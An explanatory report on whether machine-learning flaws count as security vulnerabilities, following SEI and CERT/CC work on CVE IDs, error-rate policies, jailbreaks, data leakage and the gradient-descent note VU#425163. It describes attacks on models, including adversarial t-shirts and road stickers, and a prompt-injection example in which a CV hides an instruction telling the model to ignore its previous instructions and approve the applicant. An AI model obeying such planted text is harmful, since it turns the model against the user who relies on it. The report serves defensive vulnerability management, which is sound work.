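# How the Software Engineering Institute analyses whether machine-learning flaws are vulnerabilities

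## The institutions and terms behind the question

Researchers designed a pattern that, when printed on the front of a t-shirt, hides the wearer from an object detector (a trained model that picks out people and things in camera images). A security analyst who normally handles reports of faulty software would have to decide whether the t-shirt demonstrates a vulnerability and, if it does, whether the vulnerability is in the detector, the method that produced it, or the camera system in which it runs. The analyst would also face the questions that any software report raises: how severe the problem is, what would fix it and who needs to know. Security teams have fairly settled ways of answering these questions for a bug in a web browser, but mostly not for a trained model. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the t-shirt as one of its test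 cases in examining how far the existing routines apply to machine learning.

### The organisations

The four people who wrote that paper all worked at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University operates the SEI as a federally funded research and development centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is the part of the SEI that deals with vulnerabilities. It dates from 1988, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* calls it the world's first computer security incident response team. Its staff take reports from people who find flaws, pass them to the affected vendors, and publish Vulnerability Notes, which carry CERT/CC's own "VU#" numbers.

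The SEI set up a newer group, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), in November 2023 to analyse and respond to threats and incidents that arise from AI and machine learning, and to lead research on them. Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it through the same web form that CERT/CC uses for ordinary software. In 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* described how experts from both groups review reports that arrive through a new platform for AI flaws and, where they think a case warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

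### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and identifiers

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy here means whatever a system is meant to permit and forbid, even if it is unwritten. For example, a company need not write down that strangers may not read its mail. The causes of a vulnerability may be software defects, configuration or design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, or changes in the environment. A program can therefore contain a vulnerability even if every line of it does what its programmer intended. This matters for trained models because their flaws often can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

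Other bodies define a vulnerability in terms of weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in definitions that CERT/CC sets beside its own, treats a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) now combine this idea with CERT/CC's. The first half of their definition describes an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can see information), integrity (whether data and behaviour stay correct) or availability (whether the system keeps running). The second half is CERT/CC's wording, joined to the first by a semicolon, which leaves it a little unclear whether a flaw has to satisfy both.

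A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting the memory next to it. Programmers have made this mistake in many products. The general type of mistake is called a weakness, and it is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of such types that the MITRE Corporation publishes.

Suppose version 3.2 of a mail server program contains a buffer overflow that lets an attacker take control of the machine. That is a vulnerability, meaning a particular fault in a particular version of a product. It can have a CVE ID, the public identifier that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program gives to a single vulnerability. An ID for this example could be CVE-1900-0001, because the program reserves the prefix "CVE-1900-" for invented examples. A hospital that runs version 3.2 on two machines has two instances of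 the vulnerability.

Spring and colleagues order these terms from narrowest to broadest: the instance, the vulnerability in a product, and the category of weakness. Buffer overflows in two different web browsers get separate CVE IDs because they share only the type of mistake. Some copies of a vulnerable product can also be unaffected. CERT/CC gives the example of Windows 10, where a server would not be vulnerable to a flaw that can be exploited only in a special configuration if the server lacked that configuration.

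Spring and colleagues found MITRE somewhat inconsistent about what "weakness" means. They also could not tell from the CWE specification whether code that matches a weakness still counts as one if no attacker can ever reach it. They left this ambiguity unresolved, sensibly reasoning that programmers should avoid such code whatever it is called. A CVE record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, and the CVE Program recommends using a CWE entry to do so.

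MITRE assigns some IDs itself, but most come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that the program authorises to assign IDs within an agreed scope. CNAs include software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Spring and colleagues put their number at about 120 in 2020. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has since counted 510, from 42 countries and one with no national affiliation. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026) gives a figure above 530. A large and varied set of organisations therefore decides whether a new kind of flaw deserves an ID, and many of them make the products in question.

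In slides for a talk on their paper *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) say that CNAs assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in released products and in protocols, the agreed rules by which devices exchange data. CNAs do not assign them to individual instances, categories of weakness or configuration errors. The exclusion of configuration errors has since narrowed. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 2026, a CNA should generally treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability. A well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the default is still excluded.

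### Why a CVE ID matters in practice

A CVE ID is only a label, but it matters because tools and rules depend on it. A vulnerability scanner, for instance, typically identifies the software and versions on a machine, then looks them up. If it finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, the lookup returns CVE-2017-9788 and the operator knows to install a newer version. A flaw without an ID tends to be left out of this process from the start. Spring and colleagues even wrote that CVE IDs drive vulnerability management more than vulnerabilities do. They exempted only website owners, who label their configuration problems with CWE entries and the lists of the Open Web Application Security Project.

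NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which requires a CVE ID for every entry. When federal security regulations require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Spring and colleagues concluded that federal civilian agencies are in effect required to patch only vulnerabilities with CVE IDs.

That was the position in 2020, and an ID buys somewhat less now. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE and add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) has given up that aim because submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, it has given priority to three groups:

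- vulnerabilities in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps;
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses;
- vulnerabilities in software that counts as critical under Executive Order 14028.

An ID for an object detector that met none of these criteria would still get an NVD entry, but NIST would class it as lowest priority and would not add the details promptly. Scanners and patching rules could still refer to the ID, but people who sort vulnerabilities by NIST's scores would have less information.

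### Algorithms, model objects and systems

Some vulnerabilities in machine learning (ML) software are ordinary. TensorFlow, a library developers use to build models, has had buffer overflows, including CVE-2018-10055. Spring and colleagues saw no difficulty with these. A mistake in a library has a location in the code, a list of affected versions and someone who can fix it. The difficulty arises when the code works as designed but the trained model still gives an answer that an attacker has arranged.

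To say where such a flaw lies, we need to distinguish three things that people often call "the AI". An ML algorithm is the mathematical procedure that trains a model. Gradient descent, a common choice for neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce its errors on the training data. A model object is one particular trained model, with its weights and a version, which a developer may put online for others to download. An ML system is the whole deployed arrangement, which in the t-shirt case could consist of a camera, software that prepares the images, the detector, a program that raises an alarm and a guard who watches the screen.

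An ML system offers an attacker more openings than the model object alone does. Spring and colleagues give an example in which the system is vulnerable even though the model object is sound. An adversary who wants to waste an organisation's time and money tampers with the benchmark data the organisation uses to check the model's performance. The model then appears to be getting worse for no known reason, and the organisation pays to retrain it.

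The three also differ in number. One algorithm can produce thousands of model objects, and one model object can end up in many companies' products, so an ID for the algorithm would cover far more things than an ID for a single trained detector. The paper concentrates on the algorithm and the model object, which it treats as two of the more extreme places to attach an ID, and leaves points in between, such as the training data set, for later work.

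### The flaws that people report

Four kinds of reported behaviour come up repeatedly, and it helps to know them apart.

An adversarial input is an input crafted to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Examples are the t-shirt and a sticker on a stop sign that causes a self-driving car to misread the sign.

Data leakage occurs when a model reveals training data or other information that it should not. For example, a hospital's model has leaked data if outsiders can work out from its answers that a certain patient's record was in its training data, even if nobody broke into the hospital's database.

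A jailbreak is an input that makes a generative model (one that creates text, images or code) produce output its developer trained it to refuse. The person who types the input usually wants that output, so the policy it violates is the developer's.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. An assistant that reads its user's email may act on such text in a stranger's message, making the user the victim.

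Spring and colleagues discuss neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection. Their worked examples involve models that classify images or detect objects in them. Applying their reasoning to a chatbot extends it to cases they did not consider.

### Six services and a thought experiment

The paper takes its structure from a list of services that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international body, has drawn up for incident response teams. Six of the services make up vulnerability management:

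1. Discovery: a researcher, a tester or an observant user finds a flaw.
2. Report intake: a team receives the report, reviews and categorises it, and ranks it against the others that are waiting.
3. Analysis: analysts look for the root cause and develop countermeasures.
4. Coordination: the finder, the vendors and anyone else who can act share what they know, sometimes through a third party such as CERT/CC.
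5. Disclosure: those involved tell the public about the vulnerability and what to do about it, at a time on which they have ideally agreed.
6. Response: the people who run affected systems find their instances and apply a fix, which removes the vulnerability, or a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or less harmful.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, uses "vulnerability management" only for what happens after disclosure, roughly the sixth item above, but the 2020 paper and the rest of this report use the term in its wide sense.

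Spring and colleagues then ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. They go through the six services twice, first with IDs attached to algorithms and then with IDs attached to model objects, and ask at each step what analysts, vendors and operators would have to do differently. This is a thought experiment, tied to real cases where available, and they collected no new data for it. It is best at locating the step at which a familiar routine would stop working, and much weaker as evidence of how often that would happen.

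The SEI team chose the CVE ID as its test object partly for a social reason. ML researchers had been publishing attacks on models for years but had no clear line of communication with the people who deploy and defend them. Shared terms could also mislead. Many researchers use "threat model" to mean a mathematical statement of what an adversary may do, often a limit on how much of an image he may alter, whereas security teams use it to mean a finding about what real attackers can do or have already done. The SEI team hoped that an identifier both communities could recognise and use for their own purposes would at least get them talking about the same flaw. The paper leaves open whether this benefit would justify the trouble, and it makes no firm recommendation for or against the IDs.

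## Testing a reported behaviour against the definition of a vulnerability

An analyst who receives the report about the t-shirt has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability before anyone can argue about identifiers. In CERT/CC's definition the phrase "conditions or behaviors" rules out almost nothing, so most of the decision rests on "security policy". For a trained model it helps to split the definition into three questions and take them in order:

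1. Which security policy applies, and whose is it?
2. Can an adversary cause a violation of it?
3. In which deployment does the violation occur?

The inquiry can end at the first question. Suppose a student trains a detector for a class project and the t-shirt fools it. Nobody relied on the detector to find people, so no policy covers the failure. A warehouse owner who connects the same detector to an alarm does have a policy, even if unwritten, that nobody gets in at night unnoticed.

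The second question partly goes beyond the definitions. CERT/CC's definition doesn't refer to an adversary, so read literally it could cover a detector that misses people in fog. NIST's definition doesn't clearly exclude this failure either, because it covers weaknesses that a threat source triggers as well as those it exploits. Most security teams would still call the failure a reliability problem, because nobody can cause it deliberately. The analyst therefore needs to know what an attacker can do. Poisoning attacks require access to the training data, while evasion attacks require access only to the inputs of a finished model. Some attacks require a copy of the model object, but Spring and colleagues cite research showing that attackers often need only to send queries and read the answers.

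### Dependence on the deployment

Spring and colleagues argue that a vulnerability belongs to a system together with its surroundings. Their example is that buildings had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities until someone invented aircraft. Aircraft changed what could happen to the buildings without changing the buildings themselves. In the same way, they argue, ML systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars to read the signs.

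The argument goes back to *Systemic Vulnerabilities*, a talk by one of the paper's four authors (Householder, 2014). In it, Householder presented a mock security report on the Flatiron Building in New York, which said the building had inadequate defences against 315,000 pounds of aluminium and 16,000 gallons of kerosene travelling at 500 miles an hour. He scored the report for the years 1902, 1946, 2001 and 2002 with version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The base score, which reflects the flaw itself, stayed at 6.5, while the overall score rose from 7.6 in 1902 to 7.8 in 1946 and 7.9 in 2001, then fell to 7.8 in 2002. The only inputs that changed were whether a working attack existed, what remedy people had, and how well anyone had confirmed the report.

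The slides and the 2020 paper differ slightly on when the building became vulnerable. In the slides, Householder gave the building a score of 7.6 for 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew, as if the vulnerability already existed and only the attacker was missing, though this may be part of the joke. In the paper's version, the vulnerability did not yet exist. That version fits the definition better, since CERT/CC counts environmental changes as a cause of vulnerabilities and says they can arise as late as deployment.

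This complicates record-keeping. An analyst who rightly rejected a report about sign stickers in 2005 might have to accept the same report years later, even if nobody had changed the model. A model object that anyone can download can also be used in many different systems, so the same file can be part of a vulnerable system at one company and a safe one at another.

This analysis need not let developers off too easily, because a tendency to misread altered images can count as a weakness well before it becomes a vulnerability in any product. The model misread altered signs all along, and someone who knew this could have warned the carmakers.

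### When the policy is an error rate

Most security policies are easy to test. If only payroll staff may open the salary file, one successful attempt by anyone else proves a violation. The developer of a classifier usually can't promise a policy that a single error would violate, because everyone expects a statistical model to make some mistakes.

Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. It could limit false positives (harmless things the model flags) or false negatives (harmful things it misses). For a model that predicts a number, the policy could be a tolerance. An attacker who can feed the system otherwise rare inputs would then seem to violate the policy. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about.

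In a hypothetical case, a company sells a malware detector and publishes test results showing that the detector misses 1 malicious file in 100. A researcher then finds a way to alter malicious files so that they still work, and the detector misses 60 in 100 of the altered files. The difficulty is deciding whether anyone has violated the policy.

It depends on what the published figure promises. It may be no more than a statement about the test data, in which case it stays true whatever attackers do. Or it may be a promise about the malicious files that a customer actually receives. If attackers have altered a share *q* of those, the detector misses

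0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* = 0.01 + 0.59*q*

of them. Out of 1,000 malicious files it misses 10 if none are altered, about 16 if 10 are, and 69 if 100 are. On this reading the detector becomes vulnerable as the researcher's method becomes popular, which is odd. Security teams don't wait to see how many criminals use a buffer overflow before they call it a vulnerability. The customer, meanwhile, may have understood something else again, namely that an attacker can't get malware past the detector at will. One repeatable method is enough to break that promise.

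The figure of 1 in 100 is compatible with all of these promises, so the analyst has to look for the policy in the contract, the advertising or the obvious purpose of the product. I expect most analysts to side with the customer here, because people buy malware detectors to protect themselves against attackers who disguise files. For a model that sorts holiday photographs, the modest reading of its published error rate is reasonable.

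Error rates are also a poor measure of what an attacker can do with more than one try. If each altered file has an independent 60% chance of getting through, at least one of three will do so about 94% of the time. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test his files first and send only one that passes. Even at the detector's original error rate, he can expect to find one file that it misses among 100 unaltered malicious files.

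The evidence in a report needs the same care. A researcher who sends in 60 missed files may have altered 100 files, of which 60 were missed, or may have run 6,000 unaltered files and kept the 60 failures that an error rate of 1 in 100 would produce. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) makes a related point about spam filters. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and thousands of missed emails may only lead to new training data. The report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get around the filter. The paper also allows for failures so serious that a developer won't accept even one.

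A vendor could avoid much of the confusion by publishing two rates, one for ordinary files and one for files altered by an attacker with stated abilities. Research on attacks does specify the attacker's abilities, but Spring and colleagues think these specifications fall far short of a security policy. The usual limit on how much of an input the attacker may alter keeps the mathematics tractable. On a real computer, however, someone with permission to change a file can usually change all of it and has no obvious reason to stop at the limit.

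### Three reports put through the questions

In the warehouse, the answer to all three questions is yes for the t-shirt report, which describes adversarial misclassification. The owner has a policy, a burglar can buy the shirt, and the alarm depends on the detector. The shirt therefore demonstrates a vulnerability in the ML system.

The detector's developer can still dispute the first answer. The developer may have promised only accuracy on a benchmark, not resistance to disguises, in which case the fault lies with whoever connected the detector to an alarm. The third answer changes if a guard watches the screen, or if the detector only counts customers in a shop, where failing to detect someone hardly affects security.

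As for the second, Cattell and colleagues say that people often give adversarial examples low priority. They cite research in which simple techniques such as JPEG compression defeated some of them, and they consider adversarial patches possible but hard to carry out. As evidence that attackers prefer easier methods, they cite US Marines who got past an ML model with a simple trick. I don't think any of this stops the warehouse's flaw from being a vulnerability. A difficult attack may be less urgent to address, but it still violates the policy, and an easy alternative makes the policy easier to violate.

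Data leakage, such as a hospital's model revealing who was in its training data, is the clearest of the three cases because medical confidentiality is already an established policy. Outsiders can violate that policy if they can query the model, but there is probably no violation if the only people who can query it are staff who may already read the records.

The disputes are about what counts as a secret and how much of it must leak. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT was trained on its articles and could reproduce them word for word. Published articles are not confidential in the way that medical records are, so a security analyst might reasonably call this a copyright matter. An outsider's inference about a patient may also be only slightly more accurate than a guess. Deciding how accurate it must be to breach confidentiality is the error-rate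 problem again, applied to the attacker's inferences.

Researchers disagree about classification even when a flaw plainly leaks training data. Cattell and colleagues list an attack by Nasr and colleagues, which extracted training data from ChatGPT, as a "systematic error", alongside an image classifier that mislabelled people. Yet Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing, as people do for vulnerabilities. Under CERT/CC's definition, both descriptions can be right, because a systematic error can be the condition that allows the violation.

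In a jailbreak, the user has violated the developer's policy, so the first two questions seem easy. The dispute is over whether a rule about content is a *security* policy.

Many AI vendors do not treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that most vendor disclosure policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Google excludes them because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because complete mitigation may be infeasible. Other vendors exclude particular AI issues because they expect models to behave that way, or because nobody has shown a measurable effect on security.

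Google's first reason has some merit, since security teams usually want to know who the victim is. But the victim need not be another user. If the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the potential victim is the person it is used against. Phone "jailbreaking", which shares the name, is also a precedent. People who jailbreak their own phones evade the manufacturer's restrictions, and manufacturers treat the flaws they use as vulnerabilities. The comparison is imperfect, because a flaw in a phone's software often helps someone attack other people's phones as well.

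Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability can depend on how the model is deployed. The hardest case to decide is a chatbot that only displays text to the person who asked for it. If a model's output can change someone else's account, the jailbreak violates an ordinary rule about who may do what. Piao and colleagues quote one policy that accepts reports only if the output changes a victim's account or data.

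### Whether the mechanism should matter

These disputes reflect a more general disagreement. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented perspective in which how a failure happens matters less than whether it violates a security property. If a command leaks sensitive data, the person whose data leaked is equally exposed whether the attacker fooled a database or a language model, and the company that holds the data has the same reasons to act.

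This is the natural reading of CERT/CC's definition, which has never required a faulty line of code. It is also practical, because organisations already have people and procedures for dealing with vulnerabilities. In the Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto argue that applying those procedures to machine learning would make organisations more aware of problems that too many of them overlook.

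Others hold that learned behaviour needs its own category because a model's rules are inferred from data during training rather than written by a programmer. Cattell and colleagues add that a model lacks distinct exploited and unexploited states. An intruder either controls a mail server or does not, but a misclassification looks the same whether an attacker caused it or the model erred on its own. The remedies also differ, since a developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose.

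The usual reply is that existing categories have covered unusual causes before. CERT/CC's list already includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, and neither has a simple patch. Piao and colleagues also suggest that the new thing about AI may be how much harm people expect vendors to prevent. People don't expect the maker of a spell-checker, for example, to stop it from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. On that view, a separate category for harmful output would mostly reflect a change in expectations.

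I find the outcome view convincing for leaks but less so for misclassification. A leak violates a policy that exists independently of the model, so the analyst can recognise the violation. For misclassification, she may have to reconstruct a statistical policy that nobody wrote down, and she can't tell from the outcome alone how many wrong outcomes are too many. This difference calls for better policies more than for a new term. Dempsey and Grotto take a similar position. They want to use the existing machinery, and they also want federal cybersecurity programmes to expressly address the unique vulnerabilities of AI systems.

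Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to call adversarial misclassification in models trained by gradient descent a weakness rather than a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues report two reasons. First, trained models differ in how much attacker-controlled input they face, so the training method doesn't show that an attacker can exploit a particular system. Second, the only known remedy was defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model, whereas many organisations must promptly fix anything with a CVE ID. The first reason is sound because exploitability depends on how a model is deployed. The second concerns the burden that a CVE ID creates, and doesn't show that an exploitable system has no vulnerability.

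### Limitations that nobody expects to remove

A more pessimistic position is that some of these behaviours are inherent in the technology, so reporting them as vulnerabilities misleads people into waiting for a fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a careful version of this argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns security professionals against likening prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many of them find natural.

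SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field such as the name box on a web form, and carelessly written software passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from what the user typed. The database then treats the user's text as data, even if it looks like a command.

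Prompt injection seems to be the same mistake. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model has no separate channel for the recruiter's instructions. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

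He therefore prefers to compare prompt injection with a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that the people responsible for a system must manage the risk that remains. If they can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

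David C repeatedly calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, whereas some vendors come closer to saying it is not one. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that model security issues do not fit well in bug bounty programmes because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that anyone can fix directly. Piao and colleagues remark that such statements amount to an admission that vendors ship products they can never fix, or at least not directly.

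CERT/CC's definition does not require that anyone be able to remove a vulnerability, so the vendors' argument fails as an argument about definitions. The recruiter's policy is that applicants don't approve their own applications, and the hidden line violates it. The vendors do have a point about bounties, because a company that pays for every new wording of the same attack may learn very little.

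Current language models cannot separate instructions from data. This limitation becomes a vulnerability when a system lets the model take actions. A recruiter who reads every CV himself and uses the model only to fix the formatting has little to fear from an instruction hidden in one. If the model can also send invitations and search the personnel files, the same instruction may let an outsider do both. David C similarly says that the damage from prompt injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

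A claim that a flaw is "inherent" also needs a date. David C writes about current models and says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. How well particular defences last has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be worked out from the definition of a vulnerability.

### Flaws defined by what a model is for

Sven Cattell and two co-authors propose dropping the requirement of a security policy. Cattell works at AI Village, a community that tests the security of AI, and his co-authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. They define a "flaw" as any unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent is the model's stated purpose, including its uses, audience and expected performance. The scope is the model's boundaries, including what it is not for and the limitations its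 developers already know about.

The vendor would set out both in an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users. In one sample statement, the vendor of a malware detector promises a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1, measured on each customer's accumulated data, for customers with more than 100 endpoints (computers and other devices). This is much more precise than "misses 1 in 100". Under such a card, the invented detector would stay within its stated intent until attackers had altered more than about 15% of the malicious files a customer received.

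Cattell and colleagues call the accompanying procedure Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A finder submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor checks that the samples show what the finder claims, then decides whether the behaviour falls within the scope and contradicts the intent. It may also reject the report if it believes that an unbiased sample would show no violation. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the procedure at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, where participants would receive model cards and independent experts would settle disputes.

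One objection is that the vendor writes the card and could use it to exclude flaws. Another sample statement lists packing, a way of compressing or disguising a program, as a known vulnerability of the malware detector that the vendor has no plans to address. A researcher who altered programs only by packing them would then have nothing to report. CERT/CC's definition offers some protection because it recognises implicit policies, which a vendor can't cancel simply by writing a disclaimer. Cattell and colleagues partly answer the objection with their "common use" clause, which brings an unplanned use of a general-purpose model within the scope if enough people adopt it. However, they don't specify how many people are enough, and a use can do harm before it becomes common.

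The greatest difference from the SEI paper concerns fairness. Spring and colleagues acknowledge that deployed ML systems often embed biases and inequity, but they leave fairness and equity out of their paper because people don't usually treat a system's fidelity to a particular policy choice as a security question. Cattell and colleagues want the procedure to cover such problems. They describe a model presented as free of demographic bias. An independent auditor has confirmed this, but someone then discovers a bias against a group that the auditor had not examined. Members of that group need to know, the vendor deserves a chance to correct the model, and the auditor should test more widely next time. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to achieve these same things, although this case involves no attacker.

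The SEI's boundary is useful because an analyst can apply it without deciding what a fair result would be. Cattell and colleagues admit that reports about bias are hard to judge, since a report may itself rest on a biased sample. But the boundary separates cases that look identical to the people they affect. For example, a lender's model might wrongly turn down applicants from one district. If a rival company tampered with the training data, the lender has a vulnerability, because someone violated the integrity of its system. If the model learned the same pattern from the lender's own past decisions, the SEI leaves the case to other specialists. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the rejected applicants could report either case if the lender had promised equal treatment in its model card.

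## Whether an algorithm can have a CVE ID

An analyst who accepts that the t-shirt defeats the warehouse's alarm still has to decide what would receive a CVE ID. The broadest option is the ML algorithm that trained the detector. Spring and colleagues begin with this option and test it on a Vulnerability Note that CERT/CC had already published without a CVE ID.

CERT/CC published the note, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the items a model classifies can force arbitrary misclassifications if the model was trained with gradient descent. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution, and it notified no vendors because the note didn't describe a particular product.

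Three of the paper's four authors had helped to write the note, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

### The precedent from cryptography

Some CVE IDs name a protocol rather than a product that uses it. Spring and colleagues give the example of CVE-2019-9506, which names Bluetooth. Every implementation of a vulnerable protocol inherits the flaw, and a single ID for the protocol makes clear that its designers are responsible for the fix.

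Spring and colleagues place algorithms one level above protocols, because protocols use them as building blocks. They cite MD5 as a precedent for giving an algorithm a CVE ID. MD5 is a cryptographic algorithm that reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, or hash, and its users assume that nobody can deliberately make two files with the same hash. An attacker who can make such a pair, called a collision, could get a harmless file approved and then substitute a harmful one. This flaw is in the MD5 algorithm itself, and its ID is CVE-2004-2761.

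Security teams have rarely had to handle vulnerabilities in an algorithm itself. Spring and colleagues think the last case was probably MD5, against which collision attacks became practical in 2008.

### Applying the rules of 2020

CERT/CC is a CNA, so it could have assigned an ID itself. It would have followed version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), which took effect two weeks before the note appeared. These rules left most of the decision to the CNA and offered three criteria instead of a strict definition of a vulnerability.

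Under rule 7.1.1, a CNA had to accept that a vulnerability existed if the product's owner said so. MD5 has an owner of sorts, because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, publishes its specification. Gradient descent has several variants and no owner, and the basic version for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s. The researchers who described it are the closest thing to a vendor, but it makes little sense to hold them responsible for maintaining it. Spring and colleagues didn't think the lack of a vendor should be a big problem, since people also identify vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

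Under rule 7.1.2, a CNA was supposed to recognise a vulnerability if the flaw violated the product's security policy. Spring and colleagues proposed treating an acceptable error rate as that policy.

Rule 7.1.3 allowed, but did not require, a CNA to recognise a vulnerability if the reported flaw had a negative impact. Many models trained by gradient descent are not used to protect anything, but Spring and colleagues thought that attacks on some of them would probably affect security. CERT/CC's note gives an example in which researchers made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road. The case for calling the flaw a vulnerability therefore depended on rules 7.1.2 and 7.1.3 and on the CNA's discretion.

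The next step was to decide how many IDs to assign. Rule 7.2.5 covered flaws that originate in a specification or function that many products use:

- If there was a secure way to implement the function, each product that failed to do so got its own ID.
- If there was no secure way, all the products shared one ID.
- If the CNA was unsure, it assigned several IDs.

Spring and colleagues compare gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use to handle fractions. Many fractions can only be stored approximately this way, and mishandling the resulting errors can lead to vulnerabilities such as CVE-2006-6499. But programmers know how to avoid these vulnerabilities, and a secure coding standard for C explains how. A CVE ID therefore belongs to the program that contains the mistake.

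Nobody knew of a secure method for gradient descent. CERT/CC's note recommends adversarial training, in which developers add attack inputs to the training data. According to the note, this makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee safety. Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw should have a single CVE ID, as the flaw in MD5 does.

The remaining rules were easy to satisfy. The note was public, it fell within CERT/CC's scope as a coordinator, and anyone could use the algorithm. Rule 7.4.8 required CNAs to consider only these rules. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to qualify for a CVE ID.

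The rules supported this conclusion less firmly than it sounds. Rule 7.2.5 was mandatory only about how many IDs to assign, and the relevant criteria for whether a vulnerability existed used "should" and "may". Whether there is a secure way to use gradient descent is also debatable. An outsider can't influence the inputs of a model that sorts pictures in a locked archive, and Spring and colleagues allow that someone might use a vulnerable algorithm without exposing the flaw. If isolation counts as a secure way to use the algorithm, each product that exposes its model needs its own ID and the algorithm gets none. The MD5 precedent suggests that isolation doesn't count, because the ID names the algorithm even though a program can safely use MD5 to detect accidental damage to a file.

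### What gradient descent is supposed to do

The comparison with MD5 is weakest on the question of policy. Cryptographers expected MD5 to make collisions infeasible to find, so a practical collision attack shows that the algorithm has failed at its task. It is much harder to identify a task that gradient descent has failed at.

The note gives the mathematics. Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label, *f* the neural network and *θ* its weights. A loss function *L* measures how bad an answer is. Training aims for the weights

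*θ\** = arg min over *θ* of E[*L*(*f*(*θ*, *x*), *y*)],

where E stands for the average over inputs and labels. Finding the exact minimum is often impractical, so gradient descent looks for weights that are good enough.

The average loss can be low even if the network does badly on inputs that almost never occur. An attacker searches for these inputs. He starts with an *x* that the network labels *y*, and looks for an *x′* that differs from *x* by less than some small amount *ε* but gets a label he has chosen other than *y*. Gradient descent is meant to reduce the average loss, and it can do that while leaving many such inputs in place. Any promise that the classifier would withstand an attacker probably came from the company that sold or deployed it.

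It is also doubtful that a CVE ID should name gradient descent. Adversarial training generally still uses gradient descent and changes only the examples on which it reduces the loss. Since this makes the model harder to attack, the flaw must depend partly on what developers use the algorithm to minimise. The note doesn't claim that another training method would produce a safe model. Engineers can avoid MD5's collisions by switching to a stronger hash function, but CERT/CC had no comparable replacement to recommend for gradient descent.

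### The objections within CERT/CC

The CERT/CC analysts who saw the flaw as a weakness thought a CWE entry might suit it better than a CVE ID. They were concerned that exposure to attackers is unequal, that some policies demand prompt patching, and that nobody owns the algorithm.

The question of ownership came up repeatedly, but Spring and colleagues could not resolve it. They point out that an inventor can patent a specific model for a specific purpose but not an algorithm such as logistic regression. An unpatentable algorithm can still have an owner in the CVE sense if a standards body specifies it.

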